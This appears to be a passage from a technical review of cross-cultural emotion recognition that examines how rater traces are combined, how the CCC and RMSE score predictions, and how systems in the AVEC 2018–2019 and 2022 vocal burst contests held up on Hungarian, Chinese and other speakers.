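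A delay chosen for one group of raters may not suit another. If Chinese raters reacted a second later than German ones, a model tuned to the German delay would make its predictions a second too early, even if it identified the emotion in every Chinese face correctly.

Time warping can correct for differences in reaction time between raters, which a fixed shift can't. It stretches and squeezes each trace until its peaks line up with those of the others. Kossaifi and colleagues used canonical time warping on the short clips, which searched for the form of the traces that correlated most strongly both across raters and with the audio and video measurements. This could make the labels easier to predict from those measurements than the raters' original judgements were, and so inflate the scores of any recogniser that uses them.

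For the contests, the organisers put every trace on a scale from −1 to +1 and smoothed out brief jumps. They then rescaled the ratings so that each rater's spread matched the average spread across raters. Otherwise, a rater who swung the joystick from end to end would have had more influence than one who barely moved it.

They combined the traces with the evaluator weighted estimator, a weighted average that gives more influence to raters who agree with the others. With *K* raters, the label at time *t* is

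*y*(*t*) = *w*₁*y*₁(*t*) + *w*₂*y*₂(*t*) + … + *w*ₖ*y*ₖ(*t*)

where *y*₁(*t*) is the first rater's value at that moment and *w*₁ is that rater's weight. To find the weights, the organisers correlated each rater's trace with every trace for the recording, including the rater's own, and averaged the results. They then divided each rater's average by the sum of all the averages, so that the weights add up to 1.

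Suppose Anna, Jonas and Lena rate the valence of the woman who laughs about the tap. Anna's and Jonas's traces are similar, while Lena's often differs from both. The last column gives their ratings at the moment of the laugh.

| Rater | Correlation with Anna | With Jonas | With Lena | Average | Weight | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.733 | 0.367 | 0.5 |
| Jonas | 0.8 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.700 | 0.350 | 0.4 |
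| Lena | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.567 | 0.283 | −0.2 |

The averages add up to 2, so Anna's weight is 0.733 / 2, or 0.367. The label is 0.367 × 0.5 + 0.350 × 0.4 + 0.283 × (−0.2), which is about 0.27. A plain average would have been 0.23.

The weighting makes little difference here because every rater's average includes a perfect correlation with themselves. Without this self-correlation, Lena's weight would be 0.23 and the label 0.30. The organisers gave no weight to raters whose average was negative, but the self-correlation makes this rule lenient. With six raters, it excludes someone only if their correlations with the other five average below −0.2.

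The estimator also treats agreement with other raters as a sign of accuracy. This is usually reasonable, since a rater who has stopped paying attention will rarely agree with the others. But Lena may have been the only one to notice that the laugh was scornful, and the estimator would still give her ratings the least weight.

*A Physiologically-Adapted Gold Standard for Arousal during Stress* (2021) describes Rater Aligned Annotation Weighting, a method for combining traces that lines them up with time warping and then weights them by agreement. In 2018 Ringeval and colleagues ran a contest to find better ways to combine traces, using French conversations that six people had rated. They ranked each team's gold standard by how well a standard recogniser could predict it. Because a team could have won with smooth, predictable labels that ignored the raters, they also checked that the labels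 kept enough of the original variation.

### How well the raters agree

Ringeval and colleagues published figures for the German raters' agreement in 2017. Their averages include each rater's correlation with themselves, which is always 1, so they overstate the agreement. Removing these self-correlations gives the average correlation between two different raters.

| Scale | Average agreement as published | Average correlation between different raters |
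|---|---|---|
| Arousal | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Valence | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Liking | 0.50 | 0.39 |

These correlations are low for raters who shared a language and were nearly the same age. Averaging six raters' scores helps a great deal, because their individual quirks partly cancel out. A standard formula from psychometrics estimates how closely the average of *K* raters would correlate with the average of a very large group of similar raters. If *r* is the typical correlation between two raters, the estimate is the square root of *Kr* / (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*). For arousal, with six raters and *r* = 0.28, this gives 0.84.

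Even a recogniser that predicted exactly how young Germans in general see each speaker would only reach a correlation of about 0.84 with the arousal labels. If the Chinese raters agreed less, with an *r* of 0.15, an equally good recogniser of Chinese speakers would reach at most 0.72, even though it made no mistakes about faces or voices.

The size of this effect in the contests is unknown. Ringeval and colleagues gave the number of Hungarian and Chinese raters in their 2018 and 2019 papers, but not how well they agreed, and Kossaifi and colleagues didn't report agreement for any of the six cultures. Mathur, Adolphs and Matarić (2022), in *Towards Intercultural Affect Recognition*, kept the 510 of 538 short clips for which the raters' traces correlated above zero. This is a lenient test, and about 5% of the clips failed it.

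### When the raters change with the speakers

The SEWA team always hired raters from the speaker's own culture so that they would notice subtle changes in emotion. Mallol-Ragolta and colleagues also consider this necessary for reliable labels, and the in-group advantage supports this choice. But no recording in SEWA therefore has ratings from two cultures, and the raters' culture changes whenever the speakers' culture does.

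Suppose a recogniser trained on German labels gives a Chinese man's small smile a valence of 0.2, while Chinese raters give it 0.5. The same error of 0.3 could arise in three ways. The man may show pleasure less openly than most Germans, and the raters allow for his restraint while the recogniser doesn't. This would be a difference in expression. Or he may smile just as a German would, but Chinese raters see more pleasure in that smile than German raters do, which would be a difference in perception. Or both groups may see the same amount of pleasure, but the Chinese raters push the joystick further to report it.

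Researchers could separate some of these causes with a balanced design, in which German and Chinese raters both judge all the recordings. If the two groups gave the Chinese speakers the same ratings and the recogniser still failed on them, the raters' culture could not be the reason. If Chinese raters gave both German and Chinese speakers higher ratings than German raters did, the cause would be how they perceive emotion or how they use the scale. Those two are harder to tell apart, but asking raters which of two clips seems more pleasant would help, since the answer doesn't depend on how far someone pushes a joystick. Ringeval and colleagues note that people seem to be better at comparing options than at giving them absolute values.

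Srinivasan and Martinez found that people from several cultures agreed about the valence of widely shared facial expressions but not about their arousal. For expressions found in only some cultures, people agreed about valence and arousal but not about which emotion they were seeing. If this also holds for conversations, using raters from another culture should change valence labels less than arousal labels, at least for widely shared expressions.

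There is also evidence that cultures use intensity scales differently. In the ten-culture study of 1987, Ekman and colleagues found that people across cultures agreed on which of two expressions of an emotion was stronger, but differed in how intense they rated each one. A recogniser trained on one culture's labels could therefore rank another culture's expressions correctly but predict the wrong intensity ratings.

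Two recent studies suggest that differences in perception are real but limited. In the six-country study by Brooks and colleagues, the shared pattern left 37% of the variation in meaning unexplained, and differences in perception can account for at most that much. Geng and colleagues found that Chinese and German listeners differed in accuracy by 3 points on Chinese speech and by 18 points on German speech, though with so few listeners the 3-point gap could easily be chance. In all of these studies, people judged photographs or short recordings instead of using a joystick to rate a conversation as it went on, so the results give only a rough idea of how much a change of raters lowers a contest score.

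Labels can be adjusted so that every group uses the scale in the same way. In Ringeval (2016), where raters judged the same recordings, shifting each rater's average to zero raised their agreement, measured by CCC, from 0.28 to 0.33 for arousal and from 0.37 to 0.43 for valence. But it also forced the average emotion to be neutral, and the share of positive valence ratings fell from 70.5% to 44.8%. Applied separately to German and Chinese labels, the same adjustment would remove a difference in how the raters use the joystick, but also any real difference in how cheerful the two groups of speakers were.

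### What the CCC rewards and punishes

The contests score predictions with the concordance correlation coefficient. If *ρ* is the ordinary correlation between predictions and labels, *σ*ₓ and *σ*ᵧ are their standard deviations (how widely each spreads around its mean) and *μ*ₓ and *μ*ᵧ are their means, then

CCC = 2*ρσ*ₓ*σ*ᵧ / (*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ² + (*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ)²)

Suppose the correlation is 0.6, both standard deviations are 0.2 and the means are equal. The top of the fraction is 2 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.048 and the bottom is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, so the CCC is 0.60, the same as the correlation. If every prediction is then raised by 0.2, the correlation doesn't change, because the predictions still rise and fall at the same moments. But the bottom of the fraction grows by 0.2², to 0.12, and the CCC drops to 0.40.

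This kind of drop could occur if Chinese raters rated everything 0.2 lower on the scale than German raters did. The recogniser's score would fall by a third even if it tracked Chinese speakers' emotions as well as German speakers'. Reporting the correlation alongside the CCC would reveal this, since only the CCC would fall.

A common alternative is the root mean square error (RMSE). To calculate it, researchers square the difference between each prediction and its label, average the squares and take the square root. A lower RMSE is better. The table compares the two measures for labels with a standard deviation of 0.2.

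| Predictions | Correlation | CCC | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct mean and spread | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Correct mean, half the spread | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Correct spread, mean 0.2 too high | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Always the mean of the labels | undefined | 0 | 0.20 |

The last row describes a program that ignores the recording and gives the same number every time. Its RMSE is 0.20, better than the 0.27 of the recogniser whose predictions are 0.2 too high, even though that recogniser follows the speaker's emotion. Its CCC is 0, compared with 0.40 for the recogniser. The second row shows a milder version of this problem, where halving the spread improves the RMSE but lowers the CCC. Predicting close to the average when uncertain lowers a model's RMSE, so RMSE is a poor test of whether the model has recognised any emotion. Mathur and colleagues relied on RMSE to compare SEWA's six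 cultures, so this limitation applies to their study.

The choice of measure also affects what a model learns. Kossaifi and colleagues trained two versions of the same type of image network on SEWA, one to minimise RMSE and the other to maximise the CCC. The second version reached a CCC of 0.29 for arousal and 0.35 for valence, compared with 0.11 and 0.27 for the first. Its ordinary correlation for arousal was also higher, at 0.35 compared with 0.13, so the improvement did not come only from adjusting the mean and spread of the predictions.

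RMSE is still useful because it gives the typical size of an error in the units of the scale and doesn't become unstable when the labels barely change. The CCC depends heavily on how much the labels vary. In the example with predictions 0.2 too high, halving both standard deviations to 0.1 lowers the CCC from 0.40 to 0.20, even though the correlation and the shift stay the same. If one culture's raters use a narrower part of the scale, the same shift will therefore lower a recogniser's CCC more for that culture.

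### One score for a culture or one for each recording

Researchers can calculate the CCC for each recording and average the results, which gives the per-sequence CCC. They can also join all the recordings from a culture into one long series and calculate a single total CCC. The two values can differ greatly.

In two recordings of equal length, a cheerful speaker's valence might average 0.4 and a gloomy speaker's −0.4, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. A model that predicts exactly 0.4 throughout the first recording and exactly −0.4 throughout the second misses all the variation within each recording, so its per-sequence CCC is 0. But its total CCC is 0.97, because most of the variation in the joined series comes from the difference between the two speakers.

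The per-sequence CCC has the opposite weakness, because it can be low even when errors are tiny if a speaker's emotion hardly changes. If a label on a scale from −1 to +1 has a standard deviation of 0.02, and the predictions follow its changes exactly but are 0.05 too high, the CCC for that recording is only 0.24, even though few people would notice the error.

Ringeval and colleagues chose the total CCC for the 2018 cross-cultural contest because they wanted predictions that were accurate overall. They acknowledged that a model can score well on this measure even if it only gets the average label right. In 2019 Ringeval and colleagues again joined each culture's recordings before calculating the score.

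This choice makes scores harder to compare between cultures. If the two speakers in the example had averages of 0.1 and −0.1, a model that again predicted only each person's average would have a total CCC of 0.67 instead of 0.97. The score would be lower only because the speakers differed less from each other. A recogniser could therefore score lower on Chinese speakers than on Germans partly because the Chinese volunteers, or the ratings they received, were more alike.

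## The AVEC cross-cultural contests of 2018 and 2019

AVEC began in 2011. Its 2017 emotion task used only SEWA's German conversations. In 2018 the organisers added Hungarian conversations, so teams had to train on one culture and predict ratings in another. They added Chinese conversations in 2019. In both 2018 and 2019, the cross-cultural task was one of three, and the others dealt with topics such as bipolar disorder and depression.

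### Who was in the training and test sets

The organisers divided the speakers into three sets. Teams trained their systems on the training set, compared different versions on the development set and received their official scores on the test set. The table shows how the organisers used each group of speakers.

| Speakers | Length of recordings | Use in 2018 | Use in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 Germans | 93 min | Training | Training |
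| 14 Germans | 38 min | Development | Development |
| 16 Germans | 47 min | Test | Test |
| 34 Hungarians | 68 min | Test | Training |
| 14 Hungarians | 29 min | Test | Development |
| 18 Hungarians | 36 min | Test | Test |
| 70 Chinese | 198 min | Not used | Test |

All 66 Hungarians were in the test set in 2018. In 2019, 48 of them moved to the training and development sets, leaving 18 for testing. The 2019 Hungarian scores therefore come from fewer people, and they no longer measure transfer to an unfamiliar culture, because the systems were trained on other Hungarians. The Chinese speakers were the only new target culture that year.

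The samples are small. In 2018 a system had to learn how emotion looks and sounds from 34 people who talked for about an hour and a half in total. The 16 German test speakers took part in pairs, so they probably represent only eight conversations, and one unusually cheerful pair could noticeably change the score. The recordings also differ in length, averaging about 2 minutes 50 seconds for the Germans and Chinese but only about 2 minutes for the Hungarians.

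The contests tested transfer in one direction, to Hungarians in 2018 and to Chinese speakers in 2019. They did not require entrants to train on Chinese speakers and test on Germans, which would have shown whether the Germans were simply easier to predict. Mathur and colleagues later studied transfer among all six SEWA cultures and describe their work as the first systematic study of its kind.

### Hidden labels and five attempts

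Teams that signed a licence agreement could download the recordings, including the test set, but the organisers withheld the test labels. Teams could use any measurements and any learning method as long as they kept to the three sets. They emailed their predictions to the organisers, who usually returned scores within 24 hours on working days.

Each team could submit results for scoring against the hidden labels five times. Without a limit, a team could have submitted hundreds of slightly different systems and kept whichever happened to fit those labels best. Teams could test as often as they liked on the development set, so their scores there are usually too high.

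Ringeval and colleagues ranked the 2018 entries by total CCC, averaged over arousal, valence and liking. Each team also needed an accepted, peer-reviewed paper describing its method. The organisers did not compete, but they checked the best system's results.

*Summary for AVEC 2018* (Ringeval, Schuller and colleagues, 2018) reports that 44 teams took part in the cross-cultural task but only 8 submitted results. The following year, 38 took part and 7 submitted results, according to *AVEC’19* (Ringeval, Schuller and colleagues, 2019). When the organisers looked back on the 2018 contest, they discussed only three entries, and their statement that every entrant's system did worse on the Hungarians refers to those three.

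### How the baseline worked

Each year the organisers published a baseline, a complete system that gave teams a starting point and a score to beat. It measured the face and voice, predicted emotion from each set of measurements separately, and then combined the predictions.

The free program OpenFace estimated the strength of 17 facial action units in every video frame. The baseline then calculated the mean and standard deviation of each action unit over the preceding four seconds, repeating this every tenth of a second to match the labels.

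Suppose the woman who laughs about the tap raises her lip corners (unit 12) at strength 3 for one second and keeps them at 0 the rest of the time. In a four-second window that contains the whole laugh, unit 12 has a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of about 1.3. A faint smile held at 0.75 for the whole window would have the same mean but a standard deviation of 0, so the two numbers together distinguish a burst of laughter from a steady smile.

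The baseline's voice measures included eGeMAPS, a standard set of 88 measurements of properties such as pitch, loudness and voice quality, and a "bag of audio words". For the latter, software picked 100 short slices of sound at random as a dictionary, matched every slice in a window to its closest dictionary entry and counted how often each entry occurred. Like word counts for a document, these counts don't record order.

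A third method, Deep Spectrum, plotted the voice's energy at each frequency over time as an image, then fed the image to AlexNet, a neural network trained to recognise objects in photographs. The baseline used 4,096 numbers from one of AlexNet's inner layers to describe the voice. AlexNet was not trained on speech, but the patterns it learned to detect in photographs can also help describe these plots. Deep Spectrum used one-second windows in 2018 and four-second windows in 2019.

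In 2019 Ringeval and colleagues added similar image features for the face. They fed pictures of each speaker's face to two networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, already trained on Aff-Wild, a collection of face videos.

A separate recurrent network then learned to predict arousal, valence and liking from each set of measurements. Each was a small long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a type that can retain information over many steps, with one layer of 64 units and another of 32. The organisers trained each network to maximise the CCC, going through the data 50 times, and kept the version that did best on the development set, which in 2018 contained only Germans.

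Finally, a support vector machine, a simpler kind of model, combined the separate networks' predictions, which is called decision-level or "late" fusion. To estimate arousal at second 20, for instance, it could use the face and voice networks' predictions for that second and nearby moments.

The organisers supplied transcripts but did not use them in the baseline. A system trained on German words would need the Hungarian ones translated, and the organisers preferred to leave that problem to the participants.

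### From Germans to Hungarians in 2018

The table gives the baseline's CCC on the two test sets. It includes the action units, the two voice methods that the organisers tested on each scale, and the best available fusion. The organisers made one bag of audio words from eGeMAPS measurements and another from mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs).

| Scale | Measurements | German | Hungarian |
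|---|---|---|---|
| Arousal | Action units | 0.524 | 0.436 |
| Arousal | Voice, bag of audio words (eGeMAPS) | 0.247 | 0.226 |
| Arousal | Voice, Deep Spectrum | 0.101 | 0.238 |
| Arousal | Fusion | 0.470 | 0.418 |
| Valence | Action units | 0.577 | 0.405 |
| Valence | Voice, bag of audio words (eGeMAPS) | 0.268 | 0.166 |
| Valence | Voice, bag of audio words (MFCCs) | 0.229 | 0.098 |
| Valence | Fusion | 0.563 | 0.343 |

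Action units gave the highest score in every column. Their score was 17% lower on the Hungarians than on the Germans for arousal and 30% lower for valence. The voice features scored much lower on the Germans, and their valence scores also fell further, by 38% for the eGeMAPS bag of audio words and 57% for the MFCC one. For arousal, the eGeMAPS bag lost only 9%, and Deep Spectrum did better on the Hungarians than on the Germans. But Deep Spectrum's German score was only 0.101, so the network had learned little about arousal and its improvement may be chance.

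Fusion raised the arousal score on the German development set from 0.486, with action units alone, to 0.581. But on the test sets it did worse than action units alone, even for Germans. The support vector machine had probably overfitted to the 14 people in the development set.

Liking scores stayed near zero, between −0.036 and 0.060, whichever culture or measurements the organisers used. They attribute this mainly to leaving out the transcripts, since words had predicted liking best in the 2017 contest. This is plausible, because people can criticise a product while smiling and sounding cheerful.

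### The 2018 entries

The team from Renmin University of China won in 2018. Three of its four members had also been on the team that won the German-only contest the year before. *Multi-modal Multi-cultural Dimensional Continues Emotion Recognition in Dyadic Interactions* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes the winning system, which combined face, voice and words and used a recurrent network like the baseline's. Its voice features came from VGGish, a large network already trained on other audio.

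Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Multimodal Continuous Emotion Recognition with Data Augmentation Using Recurrent Neural Networks*, used the same three sources. They cut the 34 training recordings into shorter, overlapping pieces, which gives a network more examples to learn from but adds no new people. They also tried two ways to reduce the influence of the other person in the conversation. Each SEWA soundtrack contains both friends' voices, so a model may otherwise attribute one friend's excited speech to the other.

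Wataraka Gamage, Dang and colleagues (2018) predicted emotion from speech, without using the face, in *Speech-based Continuous Emotion Prediction by Learning Perception Responses related to Salient Events*. Their model treats a rating as a series of responses to salient events in speech, such as a burst of laughter. Each kind of event has a response curve with the same shape every time. When the woman laughs about the tap, for example, the model might add a bump to her predicted valence that rises for a second or two and then fades, much as a rater would push the joystick and let it return. The organisers describe the aim as finding markers of emotion that don't vary with the social or cultural setting.

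In *Continuous Emotion Recognition in Speech*, Schmitt, Cummins and Schuller collected the test scores of all three entries. The table compares them with those of the baseline's action units.

| System | Arousal, German | Arousal, Hungarian | Valence, German | Valence, Hungarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renmin team (face, voice, words) | 0.704 | 0.562 | 0.783 | 0.438 |
| Overlapping pieces (face, voice, words) | 0.599 | 0.456 | 0.721 | 0.403 |
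| Salient events (voice, words) | 0.444 | 0.310 | 0.537 | 0.241 |
| Baseline (face) | 0.524 | 0.436 | 0.577 | 0.405 |

All three entries were less accurate on the Hungarians, and each entry's score fell by a larger percentage than the baseline's. For arousal, the score fell by 20% for the Renmin team, 24% for Huang and colleagues and 30% for the salient-event model. For valence, it fell by 44% for the first two and 55% for the salient-event model.

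Most of the teams' gains over the baseline on valence disappeared when the culture changed. The Renmin system beat the baseline by 0.206 on German valence but by only 0.033 on Hungarian. Huang's system was far ahead of the baseline on German and very slightly behind it on Hungarian. One likely reason is that both systems used words, which are a good guide to valence in a language the model was trained on. The Renmin system's lead on arousal shrank less, from 0.180 on German to 0.126 on Hungarian.

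The salient-event model lost the largest share of its score, even though the researchers had designed it with cultural differences in mind. But it didn't use facial data, so it is fairer to compare it with other systems that didn't use video. Schmitt and colleagues, who had helped to organise the contest, later trained two voice-only models on the same data and found that emotion recognition from speech does not need a recurrent network. A convolutional network, which processes a fixed stretch of just under eight seconds, did as well or better on most tests. The convolutional network scored lower than the salient-event model on Hungarian valence (0.192 against 0.241) but slightly higher on Hungarian arousal (0.339 against 0.310).

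The baseline scores also understate how well emotion can be predicted from the voice. The convolutional network scored 0.536 for German arousal from the voice, more than double the baseline's voice scores and slightly above the action units' 0.524. Its arousal score fell by 37% on the Hungarians, which left it well below the action units' 0.436. Its valence score fell by 60%, from 0.479 to 0.192. Better modelling therefore made the voice as useful as the face for predicting arousal in the source culture, but not in the target culture.

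None of the three entries used domain adaptation, which adjusts a model to data unlike its training data. Ringeval and colleagues remarked on this in 2019 because such methods are common in cross-cultural tests. The 2018 scores therefore measure how well systems perform on a new culture without being adapted to it.

### Adding Chinese speakers in 2019

The 2019 baseline had the same overall design but better scores. The table gives its CCC for two sets of face measurements, one set of voice measurements and the fusion of all measurements.

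| Scale | Measurements | German | Hungarian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arousal | Action units | 0.562 | 0.527 | 0.355 |
| Arousal | Face, VGG-16 | 0.505 | 0.396 | 0.297 |
| Arousal | Voice, eGeMAPS | 0.293 | 0.272 | 0.100 |
| Arousal | Fusion | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.238 |
| Valence | Action units | 0.627 | 0.459 | 0.468 |
| Valence | Face, VGG-16 | 0.646 | 0.548 | 0.398 |
| Valence | Voice, eGeMAPS | 0.309 | 0.166 | 0.267 |
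| Valence | Fusion | 0.622 | 0.397 | 0.423 |

With action units, the Hungarian score rose 21% for arousal, from 0.436 to 0.527, and 13% for valence, from 0.405 to 0.459. The organisers report a 17.3% gain for arousal, apparently because they divided the increase by the new score instead of the old one.

The organisers suggest two possible causes for the higher Hungarian score in 2019. The system had now trained on 34 Hungarians as well as 34 Germans, and it used a newer version of OpenFace to measure the action units. If the new software caused most of the gain, the result is only weak evidence that training on the target culture helps. Training the 2019 system on Germans alone would have separated the two effects, but the organisers did not report such a test.

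The other results do little to explain the Hungarian gain. Scores for the 16 German test speakers, who were the same in both years, also rose, from 0.524 to 0.562 for arousal and from 0.577 to 0.627 for valence. Part of the Hungarian gain may therefore come from something that helped both groups, such as the new software or more training data. One of the voice methods also improved slightly, from 0.247 to 0.276 for German arousal and from 0.226 to 0.250 for Hungarian arousal. Face software can't explain that improvement, but the organisers had also changed some details of training, and the 18 Hungarians may have been easier to predict than the original 66.

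Scores were lower for the Chinese than for the Germans, and the drop was larger for arousal than for valence. For arousal, the score fell by 37% with action units and 66% with eGeMAPS. For valence, it fell by 25% with action units and 14% with eGeMAPS. Both sets of measurements predicted valence better for the Chinese than for the Hungarians, although the training data included Hungarians and no Chinese speakers. The test set had only 18 Hungarians, so a few people who were hard to read could have produced this difference.

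Adding the voice to facial action units lowered the score most for arousal in Chinese participants, from 0.355 to 0.238. Data from Germans and Hungarians, for whom the voice was a better guide to arousal, had determined how much weight the support vector machine gave each network.

Action units gave the best test results for both arousal and valence for the Chinese speakers, but VGG-16 did better on valence for the Germans and Hungarians. The organisers' statement that action units were best on both therefore holds only for the Chinese speakers. For liking, no set of measurements scored above 0.09 in any culture.

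### The 2019 entries

In *Predicting depression and emotions in the cross-roads of cultures*, Kaya, Fedotov and colleagues (2019), from Utrecht University and several other institutions, published the scores of all five of their submissions. They first removed the other person's speech from each soundtrack. They then joined the eGeMAPS measurements to the action units and compressed them with principal component analysis, which replaces many overlapping measurements with fewer combinations. They used a recurrent network to make the predictions.

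This basic system was their first submission. For the second, they trained the network on two other collections of conversations, one in English and one in French, and then adjusted it to SEWA. For the third, they added canonical correlation analysis, a method meant to make measurements from the different collections comparable. The fourth used the face and voice of both people in a conversation to predict the emotion of one of them. The fifth combined the first system's predictions for arousal and valence with the baseline's. The last row of the table gives the best baseline score for each culture.

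| System | Arousal, German | Arousal, Hungarian | Arousal, Chinese | Valence, German | Valence, Hungarian | Valence, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic system | 0.583 | 0.484 | 0.466 | 0.715 | 0.346 | 0.483 |
| English and French added | 0.641 | 0.507 | 0.406 | 0.734 | 0.359 | 0.376 |
| English and French, with correlation analysis | 0.538 | 0.451 | 0.407 | 0.688 | 0.270 | 0.384 |
| Both speakers' data | 0.632 | 0.441 | 0.349 | 0.635 | 0.277 | 0.389 |
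| Blend with baseline | 0.621 | 0.501 | 0.391 | 0.750 | 0.462 | 0.499 |
| Best baseline | 0.562 | 0.527 | 0.355 | 0.646 | 0.548 | 0.468 |

Adding English and French recordings to the training data improved results for the German speakers and slightly for the Hungarians, but lowered the Chinese scores from 0.466 to 0.406 for arousal and from 0.483 to 0.376 for valence. Kaya and colleagues note that all the added speakers had a European cultural background, and the extra training may have fitted the network more closely to European speakers.

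The team's main Chinese results, 0.466 for arousal and 0.499 for valence, come from two different submissions. The valence score may be slightly inflated, because it comes from a blend for which the researchers chose whichever of their earlier systems had scored best on the Chinese test set. The five-attempt limit is meant to restrict this kind of learning from hidden labels. The effect is probably small, since the team had only four earlier scores to learn from.

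None of the five submissions beat the best baseline on the Hungarian data. The comparison is a little unfair, because the baseline scores are the best from several systems for each culture and scale. Still, the Utrecht systems did better on Chinese valence than on Hungarian valence every time, as did the baseline using facial action units.

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Spatial Temporal Convolutional Features for Audiovisual Continuous Affect Recognition*, reported higher scores on the Chinese data, with 0.513 for arousal and 0.515 for valence. They used convolutional networks to extract features from video images and from pictures of the sound. Another network treated the points marked on the face as a connected graph to learn how neighbouring points move together. They relied on the text to predict liking.

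On the development set, the same team's scores reached 0.724 for arousal and 0.705 for valence, so the Chinese scores were 29% and 27% lower. Culture can't account for all of that fall, because researchers choose their systems partly for how well they do on the development set. Even on the German data, where the culture didn't change, the arousal score of the baseline's fusion fell from 0.629 on the development set to 0.517 on the test set.

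The Renmin team returned in 2019 with a system designed to handle the change of culture, described in *Adversarial Domain Adaption for Multi-Cultural Dimensional Emotion Recognition in Dyadic Interactions* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2019). The system used adversarial training, which trains a network to rely less on features that reveal which culture a recording comes from.

### What the organisers concluded

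When they announced the 2018 contest, the organisers, Ringeval and colleagues, were cautious about the idea that emotional expressions are largely universal. They called it a common idiom and wrote that supporting work was very hard to find in affective computing, particularly for scales such as arousal and valence. They also mentioned the argument that the way researchers ask for answers can bias studies of how people judge faces. They concluded from their own baseline that arousal and valence "can be well predicted in the Hungarian culture" by a system trained only on Germans.

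Ringeval and colleagues went further in their 2019 paper. They wrote that the 2018 baseline and entries had on the whole supported the belief in universality, because systems using the face, alone or with other sources, had been more accurate across cultures than systems using speech alone.

The organisers drew a similar conclusion from the 2019 baseline results. They wrote that the results confirm the common view that facial expressions have "a large degree of universality across cultures", compared with vocal expressions. They attributed the difference to the other functions that pitch and rhythm have in speech, such as forming the tones of Mandarin. They added that noisy recordings make the voice even harder to use.

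In the paper's closing section, the claim about faces is no longer comparative. The section states that emotion is harder to detect across cultures from audio than from video, and that this confirms "the universality of facial expressions for Asian (Chinese) and Western European cultures". Kaya and colleagues, who were not among the organisers, repeated the comparative claim in their own 2019 paper, writing that the 2018 results support the idea that facial expressions are "much more universal" than emotional expression in speech.

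## Contests on vocal bursts and humour

The AVEC organisers attributed the weaker results for the voice partly to language, because speakers also use pitch and rhythm to form words and sentences. Vocal bursts, which are wordless sounds such as laughs, sighs, gasps and screams, offer a way to test that explanation. If language is the main reason voice models do badly in a new culture, they should do better there on vocal bursts than on speech.

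Vocal bursts are also an easier test than ordinary speech in some ways. *Sensing Emotion in Voices*, which validates a database of such sounds, notes that they have a wider pitch range than speech and often accompany intense emotion. Phone calls and job interviews consist mostly of words, so a system that recognises emotion in screams and laughs could still fail on nearly everything a person says.

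### Recordings from four countries

The Expressive Vocalizations (ExVo) contest in July 2022 and the Affective Vocal Bursts (A-VB) contest in October 2022 used the same collection of vocal bursts. Baird, Tzirakis and colleagues (2022), in *The ICML 2022 Expressive Vocalizations Workshop and Competition*, describe 59,201 recordings of 1,702 people aged 20 to 39. Each recording lasts about two seconds, and together they last nearly 37 hours. The organisers divided the speakers into training, validation and test sets of similar size, and published the speakers' countries for the training and validation sets.

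| Country | Language | Training speakers | Validation speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | English | 244 | 244 |
| United States | English | 206 | 206 |
| China | Mandarin | 79 | 76 |
| Venezuela | Spanish | 42 | 42 |

Each speaker imitated a "seed" recording of a vocal burst at home, trying to convey a similar emotion. This produced many examples of rare sounds, such as cries of horror. It probably also made the countries seem more alike, because a Venezuelan can copy a stranger's sigh well even if she would never sigh that way herself.

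On average, 85 people rated each sound for the intensity of ten emotions, including amusement, awkwardness, fear and triumph. These labels were probably much more reliable than those in SEWA, because only five or six people rated each AVEC conversation. If two raters' scores typically correlate at only 0.15, then by the formula applied earlier to the AVEC labels, the highest correlation a perfect recogniser could reach with the labels rises from 0.72 with six raters to 0.97 with 85.

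### ExVo and the guess at a speaker's country

One ExVo task required a single model to predict the ten emotions and the speaker's age and country. On the validation set, the organisers' best baseline identified the country correctly 51% of the time, averaged over the four countries, compared with 25% for guessing. Baird and colleagues say this is lower than one would expect from speech and conclude that vocal bursts are very similar across cultures.

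That conclusion is stronger than the result allows. Imitating seed recordings would make the sounds similar whether or not people in the four countries normally laugh and gasp alike. On the other hand, the model may have recognised some countries by their microphones. When the organisers tried to generate artificial vocal bursts, they got meaningful results only after restricting the training data to American recordings, which they suspect had less background noise. If they are right, some of the 51% reflects recording quality, and the sounds themselves are harder to tell apart than that figure suggests.

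The scoring also makes it hard to learn much about emotion from this task. The organisers combined the results with a harmonic mean, an average that gives most influence to the lowest value:

score = 3 / (1/CCC + 1/UAR + MAE)

Here the CCC measures how well emotion is predicted, UAR (unweighted average recall) is the share of each country's speakers identified correctly, averaged across countries, and MAE (mean absolute error) is the error in predicted age, in years. On the validation set, the best baseline had a CCC of 0.416, a UAR of 0.506 and an MAE of 4.222 years, for a combined score of 0.349. Perfect emotion predictions alone would have raised that score only to 0.417.

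*The ICML Expressive Vocalizations Workshop & Competition 2022* (Baird, Tzirakis and colleagues, 2022) reports that the winning team, NLPros, scored 0.435 on the test set, compared with 0.335 for the baseline. A better emotion model alone could hardly have produced that score, so the team almost certainly improved its predictions of age or country as well.

In another ExVo task, teams predicted only the ten emotions and received two labelled sounds from every test speaker to adjust their models to that person. The winning team, from the University of Tokyo, reached a CCC of 0.739, compared with the baseline's 0.444. Better models probably explain most of the gain. Three months later, the winner of an A-VB task with the same recordings and emotions reached 0.730 without any labelled sounds from the test speakers.

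### Predicting each country's own ratings

A-VB included a task called Culture, in which the correct answer depended on the listeners' country. For a laugh recorded in China, the label was the average rating from Chinese listeners only. If Chinese listeners rated the laugh 50 for awkwardness and 30 for amusement, while Americans rated it 20 and 60, a model that predicted the American ratings exactly would be wrong.

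The table compares scores from the Culture task with scores from the High task, which used the same ten emotions but didn't restrict the ratings to the speaker's country. The scores come from *The ACII Affective Vocal Bursts (A-VB) Workshop & Competition* by Baird, Tzirakis and colleagues (2022).

| Team | CCC, High | CCC, Culture | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best baseline | 0.569 | 0.440 | −23% |
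| TeamEP-ITS | 0.655 | 0.520 | −21% |
| HCAI | 0.685 | 0.526 | −23% |
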